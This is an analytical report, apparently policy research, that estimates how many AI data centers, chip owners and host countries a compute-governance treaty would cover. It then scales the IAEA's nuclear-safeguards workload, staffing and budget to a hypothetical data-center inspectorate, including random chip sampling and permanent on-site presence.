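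At the five largest sites' average number of chips per megawatt, 5 megawatts of computing equipment can run about 5,500 H100-equivalents. On the curve above, about 600 AI sites are at least that large, and they hold roughly 70% of the world's capacity. But a power rule would also cover data centers that store files, host websites or process payments. Around 500 data centers of all kinds had more than 10 megawatts in 2024, when AI used a minority of data center power, and many more must have exceeded 5. AI's share has grown since then, so a smaller share of the sites covered would now be irrelevant to AI. If half of the sites above 5 megawatts had no significant number of AI chips, the rule would cover about 1,200 sites instead of 600.

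Someone would then have to exclude the other 600. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers report their chips and that inspectors visit to confirm the reports. A site without AI chips would therefore need at least one declaration, and perhaps a visit, to prove that the rules don't apply to it. It might need another whenever the owner replaced its servers.

The rule would also have to specify whether its megawatt threshold refers to computing equipment, total site capacity or average consumption. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to the power that the computers need, so a site with 4 megawatts of computing equipment could have a total capacity of 5 or 6 megawatts. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The choice of measure could therefore determine whether the rule covers an operator.

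Power is also a poor measure of computing capacity. Colossus 2 has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses different chips, has about 800. A 5-megawatt threshold would therefore allow about 5,900 H100-equivalents with one kind of hardware and 3,900 with the other. As chips become more efficient, a site below the threshold will be able to hold more computing capacity.

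A combined rule makes more sense. Governments could use sites' power draw to list candidates, then apply the duties only to those with enough AI chips. This would still miss small clusters, since 16 H100-equivalents need only about 15 to 20 kilowatts.

### Firms that own the chips and firms that use them

Ownership is much more concentrated than the sites are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

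At a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, a regime would deal with very few owners. In June 2026, ten companies owned the 25 sites above that size. The five hyperscalers owned 19, SpaceXAI owned two, and Alibaba, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and the data center operator DayOne owned one each.

Counting the companies that use the chips gives a different list. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent almost all of it. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for December 2025, with 90% confidence intervals, are

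- OpenAI, 1.7 million H100-equivalents (1.3 to 2.2 million)
- Google DeepMind, 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5 million)
- Anthropic, 1.2 million (0.8 to 1.7 million)
- Meta Superintelligence Labs, 1.0 million (0.6 to 1.6 million)
- SpaceXAI, 0.6 million (0.55 to 0.7 million)

These five frontier developers together used about 6 million AI chips, or 38% of those running at the time. Rules that applied only to frontier developers would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips uncovered, while covering only chip owners would miss two of the three largest developers on the list.

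If the rules covered both owners and users, many sites would have more than one firm reporting on them. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. At Sines in Portugal, the developer Start Campus built the site, the cloud company Nscale is the listed owner, and Microsoft is the user. How a site is divided among its users is often secret, so a regulator would probably have to ask each user.

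At lower thresholds, the number of owners must rise much faster than the hyperscalers' share falls. If the owners of the 67,000 sites in the last row of the table had three sites each on average, a regime would deal with more than 20,000 organizations, including universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. Three is only an illustration, but any plausible average gives thousands of owners with no experience of arms control or export licensing.

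### Countries that host the chips

Of the 25 largest known sites in June 2026, 23 were in the United States, one was in China and one was in Malaysia. The 14 smaller known sites add only two more countries, Indonesia and Portugal. These counts are minimums because Epoch AI covers mostly American sites, even though it includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counted three Chinese sites among more than 60 large ones that were running or under construction in July.

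Chip deliveries are less concentrated by country than the largest data centers are. The United States has received 72% of the world's capacity since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026, but it has 94% of the capacity at the 25 largest known sites. This is probably partly because other countries have large data centers that Epoch AI hasn't found, and partly because they keep more of their chips in smaller ones. About 10% of deliveries since 2022 went to China, and the remaining 18%, several million H100-equivalents, went to other countries.

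The number of jurisdictions could rise quickly in Europe. According to the think tank interface, the European Union plans 19 "AI factories" for researchers and small companies, with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and the European Commission has proposed five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 each. A regime with a threshold of 100,000 would cover only the gigafactories, while a threshold of 10,000 could cover all 24 sites and would involve many more national governments. As recently as May 2025, Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France as having only marginal roles in AI clusters.

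There is no published count of host countries at each threshold. At a threshold of 100,000, the number is probably between three and ten. The United Arab Emirates is among the next likely additions, as Epoch AI expected its Stargate site to reach 250,000 in December 2026. At 10,000, the European plans alone suggest 20 or more countries. At 16, a regime would probably cover most countries with a research university, which is more than 100.

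A country can also matter without hosting chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers 47 countries and territories with a place in the AI supply chain, including Bolivia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, presumably because of their minerals. It also distinguishes between hosting an activity and being home to the company behind it. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has four positions on its territory and one held by its companies.

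Both the location of a data center and its ownership affect who has to cooperate. Inspectors need permission from the country where the data center is, while the owner's records may be in another country. Liu and Turobov note that neither location nor ownership by itself gives a government control. For a site such as Oracle's in Batam, Indonesia, a regime would probably need help from both the Indonesian and US governments.

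### How quickly are the numbers growing?

The number of very large sites has grown faster than the number of chips. Colossus 1 became the first known site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Epoch AI's database shows three such sites in June 2025, 11 at the end of that year, and 25 in June 2026. The database mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it may miss some older ones, but those omissions alone could not explain an eightfold increase in one year.

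Such rapid growth can't continue for long at the same threshold, because it partly reflects many companies reaching 100,000 at about the same time. If every site grew 2.5 times in a year and nobody built new ones, the number of sites above a fixed threshold would roughly double under the curve with α = 0.8. An inspectorate that visited every site above 10,000 would then need to double its visits each year.

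Forecasts for individual sites have been fairly accurate over a few months. The table compares Epoch AI's June 2026 projections for late November with its estimates at that time.

| Site | Projected in June (H100-equivalents) | Estimated in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | 0.82 million | 0.82 million |
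| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million | 0.77 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 0.74 million | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million | Below 0.77 million |

Three of the six sites were close to their projections. Colossus 2 was about a third larger than projected, while Prometheus and Cedar Rapids were behind schedule. Errors of this size would hardly matter to an inspectorate planning its next six months of work, because all six sites were far above any proposed threshold.

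Extrapolating over a longer period has been less reliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance had doubled every nine months and that the largest system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips. At that rate, the largest system would have reached about 930,000 H100-equivalents by November 2026, but Colossus 2 had more than 1.4 million.

The number of models above fixed training-compute thresholds has also risen, although the evidence for this is weaker. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first known model to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference with machine-written summaries, puts the number of such models at more than 30 by mid-2025. The true number may be higher, because many developers don't disclose their training compute.

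The number of models can grow even if the number of firms doesn't. Epoch AI says one lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs of GPT-4's size at once, and at least three labs probably had that many by the end of 2025. If developers keep using the same share of their compute for training, the number of runs above a fixed threshold could grow about as fast as the chip supply.

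Belfield expected in 2024 that only a handful of companies would be capable of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can now complete such a run in about 12 days, and ten companies had a site that large in June 2026. A site with 10,000 would take about four months, and the curve gives about 380 sites of at least that size. Hardware alone therefore no longer limits these runs to a handful of companies. Money, skilled staff and competing uses for the chips still limit them, and the number of companies that attempt such runs is probably much closer to Belfield's figure.

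A count of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP also leaves out some very capable ones. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and describes models of this size as near the frontier in 2025. To cover them, a regulator would need a threshold closer to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

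## How much work do nuclear safeguards take, and who does it?

The published designs for compute regimes don't specify a number of inspectors, but the IAEA has reported its nuclear inspectors' workload every year since 1980. It reported that in 2023 they spent 14,302 days in the field and covered 1,367 sites, or about 10.5 days per site. A core group of roughly 275 inspectors, in a department of about 850 people, does this fieldwork. The regular budget for nuclear verification in 2026 is €171 million. Effort varies so much between sites and countries that the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

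### From a state's accounts to a yearly conclusion

Safeguards start with accounts that states and their nuclear companies keep themselves. Each facility records the nuclear material it holds, receives and ships, and a national authority reports to the IAEA. The state also describes the design of its facilities and gives advance notice of transfers. By mid-2025, 127 states had joined a secure web portal for these documents, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025). States supply most of the information the agency uses, so governments and plant operators do much of the routine work.

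The agency then decides how closely to check each state. A group of specialists works out how the state could get material for a weapon, such as by diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret plant, and estimates how long each route would take. The agency checks a route more often and more intensively if it would take two years or less, or if it involves the most sensitive material. The group turns this analysis into a yearly plan of visits and office work.

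An IAEA brochure compares an inspection to a bank audit. Inspectors check a facility's records against the state's reports, then verify that the material is there. They count and weigh items, measure them with radiation detectors, and take samples for analysis. They also check that the building matches the design the state submitted. Sometimes they wipe surfaces for dust, because traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work. The samples go to the agency's laboratories near Vienna or to partner laboratories in its member states.

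Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. An unbroken seal on a container is evidence that nobody has opened it, so inspectors can check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. A camera can show that nobody has moved fuel out of a storage pond. In 2023, the agency verified 26,000 seals, almost two for every day an inspector spent in the field, and maintained 1,376 cameras.

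Finally, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state for the year and reports it to its Board of Governors. The strongest conclusion, called the "broader conclusion", is that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To receive it, a state needs an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency introduced these protocols in 1997, after undeclared nuclear work was discovered in Iraq and North Korea.

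According to the IAEA, 75 states received the broader conclusion in 2024. For 92 others, the agency could vouch only for the material each state had declared. Its conclusions for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and for India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the facilities or items under safeguards. It drew no conclusion for another 15 states, which still had an outdated exemption for small quantities of material.

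### How deadlines set the number of visits

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the agency judges losses against a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The agency had about 236,000 significant quantities under safeguards in 2023, an average of 173 per site.

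The agency also sets a deadline, which it calls a timeliness goal, for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity. The deadline is shorter for material that a state could turn into a weapon more quickly. Highly enriched uranium has a deadline of one month, as the agency reminded Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Plutonium in spent reactor fuel has a deadline of three months, because a state would first have to separate it from the rest of the fuel. Natural uranium, which a state would have to enrich or put through a reactor, has a deadline of one year.

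If visits were the only way to detect a loss, a site would need at least

n = 12 / T

visits a year, where T is the deadline in months. The table applies this to the three materials. It includes a longer deadline for spent fuel that the agency can use in states with the broader conclusion.

| Material | Deadline | Minimum visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1 month | 12 |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 3 months | 4 |
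| Plutonium in spent fuel, longer deadline | 1 year | 1 |
| Natural uranium | 1 year | 1 |

The choice of deadline therefore matters as much as the number of sites. An inspectorate with 100 sites would have to make 1,200 visits a year with a one-month deadline, but only 100 with a one-year deadline. In practice the agency has some flexibility, because inspectors can pursue several goals on one trip and can visit at random times so that a state can't predict when it could cheat undetected.

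The number of significant quantities is a much weaker guide to the work than the number of sites. Another 8 kilograms of plutonium (one significant quantity) in a storage pond that inspectors already visit adds little work, while the same amount at a new site means another journey, another set of records and another building to check.

### The yearly workload

The agency measures fieldwork in two main ways. A person-day of inspection is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for at most eight hours, so two inspectors who spend three days at a plant use six person-days. Calendar days in the field are a broader measure of the days inspectors spend away on verification work.

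The two measures can diverge. In 2021, inspectors spent 2,136 extra calendar days in COVID-19 quarantine, more than 14% of that year's days in the field. The agency had to staff those days even though they involved no inspections.

The next table compares the IAEA's 2023 figures with its 2022 figures, which come from *Nuclear Verification*. The last three rows are calculated by division.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
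|---|---|---|
| States with safeguards | 189 | 190 |
| Sites | 1,353 | 1,367 |
| Field activities | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Calendar days in the field | 14,066 | 14,302 |
| Field activities per site | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Days per site | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Days per field activity | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Field activities include ordinary inspections, checks of a facility's design, and visits under additional protocols. An average of 4.6 days per activity could mean two people away for a little over two days each.

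The totals have barely changed since. In 2024, the agency carried out more than 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 sites. In 2025, it carried out nearly 3,000 in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If the number of sites was still about 1,370, that is about 2.2 activities per site.

Work at headquarters seems to have grown faster. The agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023, and an analyst has to study each useful one. But the number of samples fell from 1,165 in 2023 to nearly 1,000 in 2025.

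### How many inspectors are there?

A brochure the IAEA wrote in 2024 describes a core group of "over 275 inspectors" in a safeguards department of almost 850 people. An issue of the agency's *Bulletin* gives about 275 inspectors who regularly go on site, among around 870 staff. Press figures for the number of inspectors are higher, ranging from about 350 to 800.

A figure of 800 or more therefore counts the whole department, including analysts, laboratory staff, equipment technicians and programmers. The figure of 350 is harder to explain, but it may include managers and specialists who can act as inspectors but seldom travel. The best figures for comparing workloads are 275 for the people who regularly do the fieldwork and 850 for the organization needed to support them.

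On these figures, each inspector spends an average of 52 calendar days a year in the field. The rest of the year goes to preparing visits, writing reports, evaluating states, training and leave. The department also employs about two people outside the core group for each inspector. Dividing total field days by the working days in a year would give a staffing estimate of about 65 people, which is less than a quarter of the actual number of inspectors and about 8% of the department.

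The headcount in 2026 is probably similar or slightly lower. In June 2025, 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts across all departments were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, according to *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (IAEA, 2025). The agency had delayed some recruitment to save money. Thirty of the safeguards department's professional staff will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027.

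New inspectors take a six-month introductory course with ten modules. Eleven people completed it in the year to June 2025, and another 11 started in March 2025. At 22 graduates a year, the agency would need more than 12 years to train 275 inspectors. It could presumably run larger classes with more money, since the present pace reflects how many people it needs to replace. But it holds many of its courses at working nuclear facilities, so it also depends on member states for sites and some of the teachers.

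### What does it cost?

The IAEA's regular operating budget for 2026 includes €171.4 million for nuclear verification, or 39% of the total, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Verification also needs €40.2 million for operations and €11.1 million for capital investment that the regular budget does not cover, so the agency has to seek voluntary contributions. Including €1 million of regular capital funding, the full requirement is €223.7 million.

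The money for the regular operating budget goes to the following activities.

| Activity | 2026 budget (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Three divisions that apply safeguards in states | 68.6 |
| Instruments | 25.0 |
| Computing and communications | 18.2 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 |
| Laboratory services | 12.6 |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 |
| Special projects and other verification | 5.1 |

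The divisions that send inspectors into the field get 40% of safeguards funding. Instruments, computing, information analysis and laboratories together cost slightly more, at €70.1 million. A budget that covers only inspectors' salaries and travel will therefore leave out most of the cost.

Using the 2023 number of sites, the 2026 operating budget is about €125,000 per site, or €12,000 per calendar day in the field. If donors covered every unfunded need, the cost would be about €164,000 per site. These figures leave out what governments and companies spend on keeping their own accounts and escorting inspectors, and any losses when a visit interrupts their work. They also leave out much of states' in-kind help. Twenty-three states and the European Commission run safeguards support programs, which had 281 separate tasks in the year to June 2025.

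The budget has grown slowly for decades. In the 1970s, the agency grew so quickly because of new safeguards agreements that member states worried about its size. In 1985, a group of the largest contributors recommended that budgets rise only with inflation, and the agency has exceeded that limit only a few times, for example after the Chernobyl accident. For 2026, member states left out a 3.8% price adjustment and kept the total at its 2025 level, so the agency can buy less with it.

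### Why some sites and countries take far more work

A nuclear power reactor is relatively easy to check, because its fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that enrich uranium, or that reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium, handle material as gas, liquid or powder. Inspectors there have to weigh it, take samples and estimate how much is stuck in the pipes. Every measurement has some error, and in a plant that processes a lot of material, a small percentage error can amount to a significant quantity. Analysts at headquarters therefore prepare statistical reports on every such plant that holds or processes more than one significant quantity.

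These plants and those that make mixed-oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium are few, but they have historically needed some of the most inspection effort. The agency helps run a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan solely to analyze samples from that site. Japan is building a mixed-oxide fuel plant and expects to finish the main building in March 2028. Inspectors are already checking its design, and the agency has built four special systems to measure the material inside the plant's glove boxes.

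A few demanding sites can distort the average. If, hypothetically, 100 of the 1,367 sites took 60 days a year each, they would use 6,000 of the 14,302 days, and the other 1,267 would average 6.6 days. Many of those other sites, such as laboratories, hold only small amounts of material, and some may go years without a visit.

Distrust of a particular country can add more work than any single plant. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA agreed to verify the limits, which meant monitoring things it doesn't normally check, including centrifuge parts in storage. It set up a separate office with over 250 staff. Most came from elsewhere in the safeguards department, which didn't permanently replace them.

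If all 250 worked on Iran full-time, they made up about 30% of the department's 850 employees and were more than 50 times the average of between four and five per state. The work remained heavy after the United States left the deal in 2018. But the agency stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the war, and by June it had carried out only one routine inspection since the halt, according to the IAEA (2026).

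The Iran office is a better guide than the average site to the work needed to verify a detailed agreement with a state suspected of cheating. But its 250 staff could use laboratories, equipment and trained inspectors that the agency already had. A new organization would have to acquire those too.

New duties can also increase the workload even if no states are added. According to one 2003 estimate, verifying a proposed ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons would triple the workload.

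### How much do lighter routines save?

The agency can do less routine checking in states with the broader conclusion, under an arrangement it calls integrated safeguards. If it has good evidence that a state has no secret reprocessing plant, diverted spent fuel is a less urgent danger, because the state has no quick way to extract the plutonium. The agency can then extend the deadline for detecting a diversion from three months to a year and inspect a reactor annually instead of quarterly. The first states moved to integrated safeguards in 2001, and 69 had done so by 2022.

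A regression analysis from 2024 tried to measure the savings. It used the agency's annual reports and safeguards statements from 1980 to 2022, and modeled the number of person-days of inspection in each year as

D = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>Q + b<sub>2</sub>E + b<sub>3</sub>F + b<sub>4</sub>A + b<sub>5</sub>R + b<sub>6</sub>I + b<sub>7</sub>X + b<sub>8</sub>Y,

where

- D is the number of person-days of inspection
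- Q is the number of significant quantities
- E is the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants
- F is the number of facilities of all kinds
- A is the number of states with additional protocols
- R is the number of remote data streams
- I is the number of states under integrated safeguards
- X is spending from voluntary contributions
- Y is the year

Each coefficient b estimates the change in person-days associated with one more unit of that variable when the others stay the same. The analysis filled single-year gaps in the data with the mean of the figures for the years before and after, and left longer gaps blank.

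In the full model, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with 176 fewer person-days of inspection a year. The model that best balanced fit and simplicity left out the total number of facilities and gave a figure of 178 fewer (p < 0.001 for both estimates). Additional protocols were associated with an increase of similar size, and inspection also rose with the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Voluntary spending made almost no difference. A third model kept only the significant variables, which were integrated safeguards, additional protocols and the year.

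States usually go through several years of closer scrutiny after an additional protocol takes effect, before they can get the broader conclusion. In the model, the two main effects are similar in size, so a state that completes this process ends up needing about as much inspection as it did before the protocol. The agency saves 176 days compared with the period of closer scrutiny but hardly any compared with the time before the protocol, though it does get stronger evidence that the state has no secret program.

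Some saving is plausible, but not one this large. A saving of 176 person-days in each of 69 states would total about 12,100 person-days a year, nearly as many as all the calendar days inspectors spent in the field in 2022. Estimates from people who have studied the routines in detail are far smaller. One from 2004 was a saving of about 5% of all inspection effort, and about 20% for reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. Another was several hundred days a year at the most common type of reactor.

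The data probably can't support a more precise answer. There are at most 43 yearly observations for eight explanatory variables, almost all of which rose over the same period, so it is difficult to separate the effect of integrated safeguards from that of additional protocols or anything else that changed at the time. The data also combine all states, so the figure of 176 is an average over countries with dozens of reactors and countries with none. Person-days of inspection exclude work at headquarters, where the new routines may have moved some of the effort.

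Support was weaker when the analysis used the number of inspections instead of person-days. Integrated safeguards had no significant effect in the models that included workload variables. Additional protocols were associated with fewer inspections, the reverse of the earlier result, and more facilities with more inspections. Integrated safeguards became significant only after the analysis dropped the workload variables. Each additional state under integrated safeguards was then associated with about 10 fewer inspections a year, but these smaller models explained little of the variation.

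The agency could still save some inspection work. In 2022, another 37 states had the necessary agreements but not the broader conclusion. The largest savings would probably come from the 11 of them that had significant nuclear activities, since the agency can't save much in countries it hardly visits. It would first have to spend several years checking those 11 more closely.

Since then, the agency has also revised how it plans inspections for states with the broader conclusion, to treat them more consistently. By mid-2025 it had applied the new method to 45 states. The expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. The agency describes the overall effect as very limited, so the largest savings from better planning may already have been made.

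### Remote monitoring

Cameras, radiation detectors and electronic seals can record what happens while inspectors are away. Inspectors at first had to collect the recordings in person, but in 1998 the agency started sending data from some of this equipment directly to headquarters. In 2022, it had access to more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states. In 2023, it remotely monitored 165 facilities, about 12% of all sites.

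The only published estimate of the savings is about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. That is about 2% of the days inspectors spent in the field in 2023, although the two units are not quite the same. The number of data streams has grown since 2010, so the savings are probably larger today.

The regression analysis found no saving. Each extra data stream was associated with about 2.5 more person-days of inspection. If the streams had caused that increase, all 1,790 would have added almost 4,500 person-days, which is hard to believe. The agency may install remote equipment where it has the most work to do. Inspectors may also have used the saved time for other tasks at the same sites, as the analysis suggests.

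Remote monitoring has advantages that aren't measured in person-days. It kept data coming from nuclear sites when the pandemic restricted travel, and from Ukraine during the war. It also lets technicians notice failing equipment before the next visit. In the year to June 2025, the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems worked more than 99.9% of the time.

People still have to review what the equipment records. The agency is automating part of this work with image-recognition software. By mid-2025 it had approved the software for seven facilities in Canada and tested it successfully for one in Japan. It reports that the software greatly reduces the time inspectors spend on surveillance images. Other new equipment saves time on site. Inspectors can check a new type of seal without sending it back to Vienna, and a laser system can detect anyone who enters a storage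 area, so each container no longer needs its own seal. Five facilities had the laser system by the end of 2024.

In June 2025, the safeguards department had about 55,600 items of equipment in use, at headquarters and in 59 states. They had cost more than €259 million, about one and a half times the yearly operating budget for verification. The agency expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment and other assets will cost more than member states have contributed for this in the past.

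## How many inspectors would data centers need?

If inspectors visited data centers about as often as the IAEA visits nuclear sites, 1,000 covered sites would require a little over 200 inspectors and a total staff of about 650. Keeping two inspectors at every site around the clock would take about 10,000 inspectors. Visits are a fairly cheap way to confirm that declared chips are still in place. Learning what the chips have computed is much harder, and more inspectors alone would not be enough.

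### Scaling up the nuclear workload

The treaty proposals give no headcount, so the following is a rough calculation that anyone can redo with different assumptions. The number of inspectors is

I = S × d / f,

where S is the number of covered sites, d is the number of field days each site takes in a year, and f is the number of field days each inspector works in a year. The IAEA's 2023 workload implies 10 to 11 field days per site and 52 per inspector, and the calculation uses 11 and 52. The agency has about 3.1 safeguards staff in total for every inspector, and it spends about €12,000 per field day.

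| Covered sites | Approximate threshold (H100-equivalents) | Field days a year | Inspectors | All staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 1,100 | 21 | 65 | €13 million |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 210 | 650 | €130 million |
| 10,000 | 170 | 110,000 | 2,100 | 6,500 | €1.3 billion |

The thresholds come from the same Pareto curve as the site counts and are just as uncertain. MIRI's threshold of 16 might cover 35,000 to 70,000 sites, which would need 7,400 to 15,000 inspectors under the same assumptions.

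The figure of 52 field days per inspector assumes that the IAEA has 275 inspectors. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number at 350, which would mean 41 days each and about 270 inspectors for 1,000 data centers. The highest press figure, 800, would raise that to 615. But 800 is close to the size of the whole safeguards department, so 615 is an estimate of total staff.

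Inspectors may also be able to travel more than 52 days a year. In one job advertisement, the IAEA tells applicants to expect around 100 days of duty travel, though some of that is probably training and meetings. If a data center inspectorate could use all 100 days for field work, 110 inspectors would be enough for 1,000 sites.

The number of days per site is also uncertain. The IAEA's average includes almost 600 small locations, such as laboratories, and inspectors visit only some of these each year. If inspectors did nearly all their fieldwork at the other 700 or so facilities, each facility took about 20 days, and 1,000 data centers with the same workload would need 390 inspectors. The IAEA says that the yearly inventory check alone at a large nuclear plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks.

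Data centers shouldn't need that much. If two inspectors visited a site twice a year, with a day of travel and two days on site each time, they would spend a total of 12 field days, very close to the nuclear average. Inspectors could spend less time on small sites. In the scenario with 10,000 sites, about 9,000 would have fewer than 3,000 H100-equivalents each. If each of these had only one visit a year, at the IAEA's average of 4.6 days, the regime would need about 1,000 inspectors instead of 2,100.

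The first few years would be busier because inspectors would have to check every site's layout and initial inventory. MIRI notes that START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

A compute agency would also need different headquarters staff. It would not need the people the IAEA employs to analyze nuclear samples, and some of the IAEA's other office work takes little time. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reports that analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining the IAEA's database of news and other public information. A ratio of 3.1 staff per inspector is therefore probably too high for an agency that only counts chips, though it may be too low for one that also studies code and training records.

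### Checking a sample of the chips

Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes. The owner declares all its chips and their serial numbers. Inspectors pick numbers from the list at random, and the data center's operator has to produce those chips. A chip with the right serial number is evidence that the owner has not secretly sold it or moved it elsewhere.

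Nuclear facilities already give the IAEA an itemized list of their material. Krawec suggests an equivalent list of data center hardware that only the verifying body could see, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it.

If M chips are missing from a declared total of N, the number inspectors must check to have a probability p of finding at least one gap is approximately

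n = N × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/M</sup>).

The table applies this to a site with 100,000 declared chips and a 95% chance of detection. It assumes that each check takes five minutes and that inspectors work eight hours a day.

| Missing chips | Chips to check | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 3 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 31 |
| 10 | 25,900 | 270 |

A pair of inspectors could therefore detect a loss of 1,000 chips on a two-day visit and still have some time to look around the building. Detecting a loss of 100 would take the same pair about three weeks.

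The sample size depends mostly on the share of chips that is missing. To detect a loss of 1%, inspectors would need to check about 260 chips at a site with 1,000 chips, and about 300 at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which has a million. This is one reason the number of sites is a better guide to staffing than the number of chips.

However, 1% of New Carlisle's chips is 10,000, enough to build a serious secret cluster. A regime would need to decide how many missing chips matter, much as the IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, inspectors at New Carlisle would have to check about 3,000, which would take 31 person-days.

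Inspectors could instead treat all the world's declared chips as one inventory. If 1,000 of about 30 million chips were missing, a random sample of 90,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, wherever they were missing from. The checks would take about 940 person-days, less than a tenth of the field days in the scenario with 1,000 sites. Most of the inspectors' time would go to travel, security procedures and finding the right racks.

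Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, did a similar calculation for a much larger industry, assuming 2.5 billion chips and a violation that would need 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. Baker estimates that the IAEA already checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year, so even the upper figure is less than four times its current workload. This assumes a large violation, though. Ten thousand H100s running for a year could do about 300 times as much computation as MIRI's treaty would allow in a single training run.

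Honest mistakes could make sampling slower than the formula suggests. Data centers replace broken hardware all the time, so some entries on any list of chips will be out of date. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, a sample of 3,000 would turn up about three apparently missing chips at a site where nobody had cheated, and inspectors would have to investigate each one.

Five minutes per chip may be enough to read a serial number but not to look for tampering. In Shavit's version, inspectors also read the chip's activity logs and check whether anyone has physically interfered with its security features. Shavit assumes that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips over 52 field days a year, each chip would take about 25 minutes, and a sample of 300 would take 16 person-days instead of three.

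Operators would also lose some computing time. Baker assumes, for illustration, that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. Examining a sample of 300 would then take up less than 0.1% of the yearly capacity of a site with 100,000 chips. Companies that don't want inspectors inside could send the selected chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests, but they would have to remove more hardware and wait for it to come back.

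### Chips that are not on the list

Inspectors who sample from the owner's list can't find chips that were never on it. An operator could put undeclared chips in an ordinary server room, in an office or behind a false wall, or move them from room to room ahead of the inspectors. Baker describes ways to look for them, though not as a policy suggestion. Inspectors could count the chips in server rooms, compare the building with its declared layout, and post people at the exits while others search. A building with six exits would need six people at the doors alone, so a thorough search takes a much bigger team than a sample does.

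Sampling also doesn't detect secret sites. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a nuclear weapons program in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, and nobody discovered how advanced it was until after the Gulf War. The agency has since investigated undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran. Baker concludes that it did so mainly because national intelligence agencies told it where to look. More inspectors at declared data centers would therefore do little to find undeclared ones. To find those, the inspectorate would need good sources of information and enough spare staff to follow up on tips.

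### What would a constant presence take?

Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. One person works about 1,750 hours after holidays, illness and training, so each post needs five people. Keeping two inspectors on duty at every site would take 1,000 people for 100 sites, 10,000 for 1,000 sites and 100,000 for 10,000 sites. That is almost 50 times as many inspectors as periodic visits would need, excluding headquarters staff.

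The best-known precedent used even more people. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. At 30 people per site, 1,000 data centers would need 30,000 inspectors. A data center probably has fewer heavy deliveries than a missile factory, but its chips are much easier to conceal than a missile.

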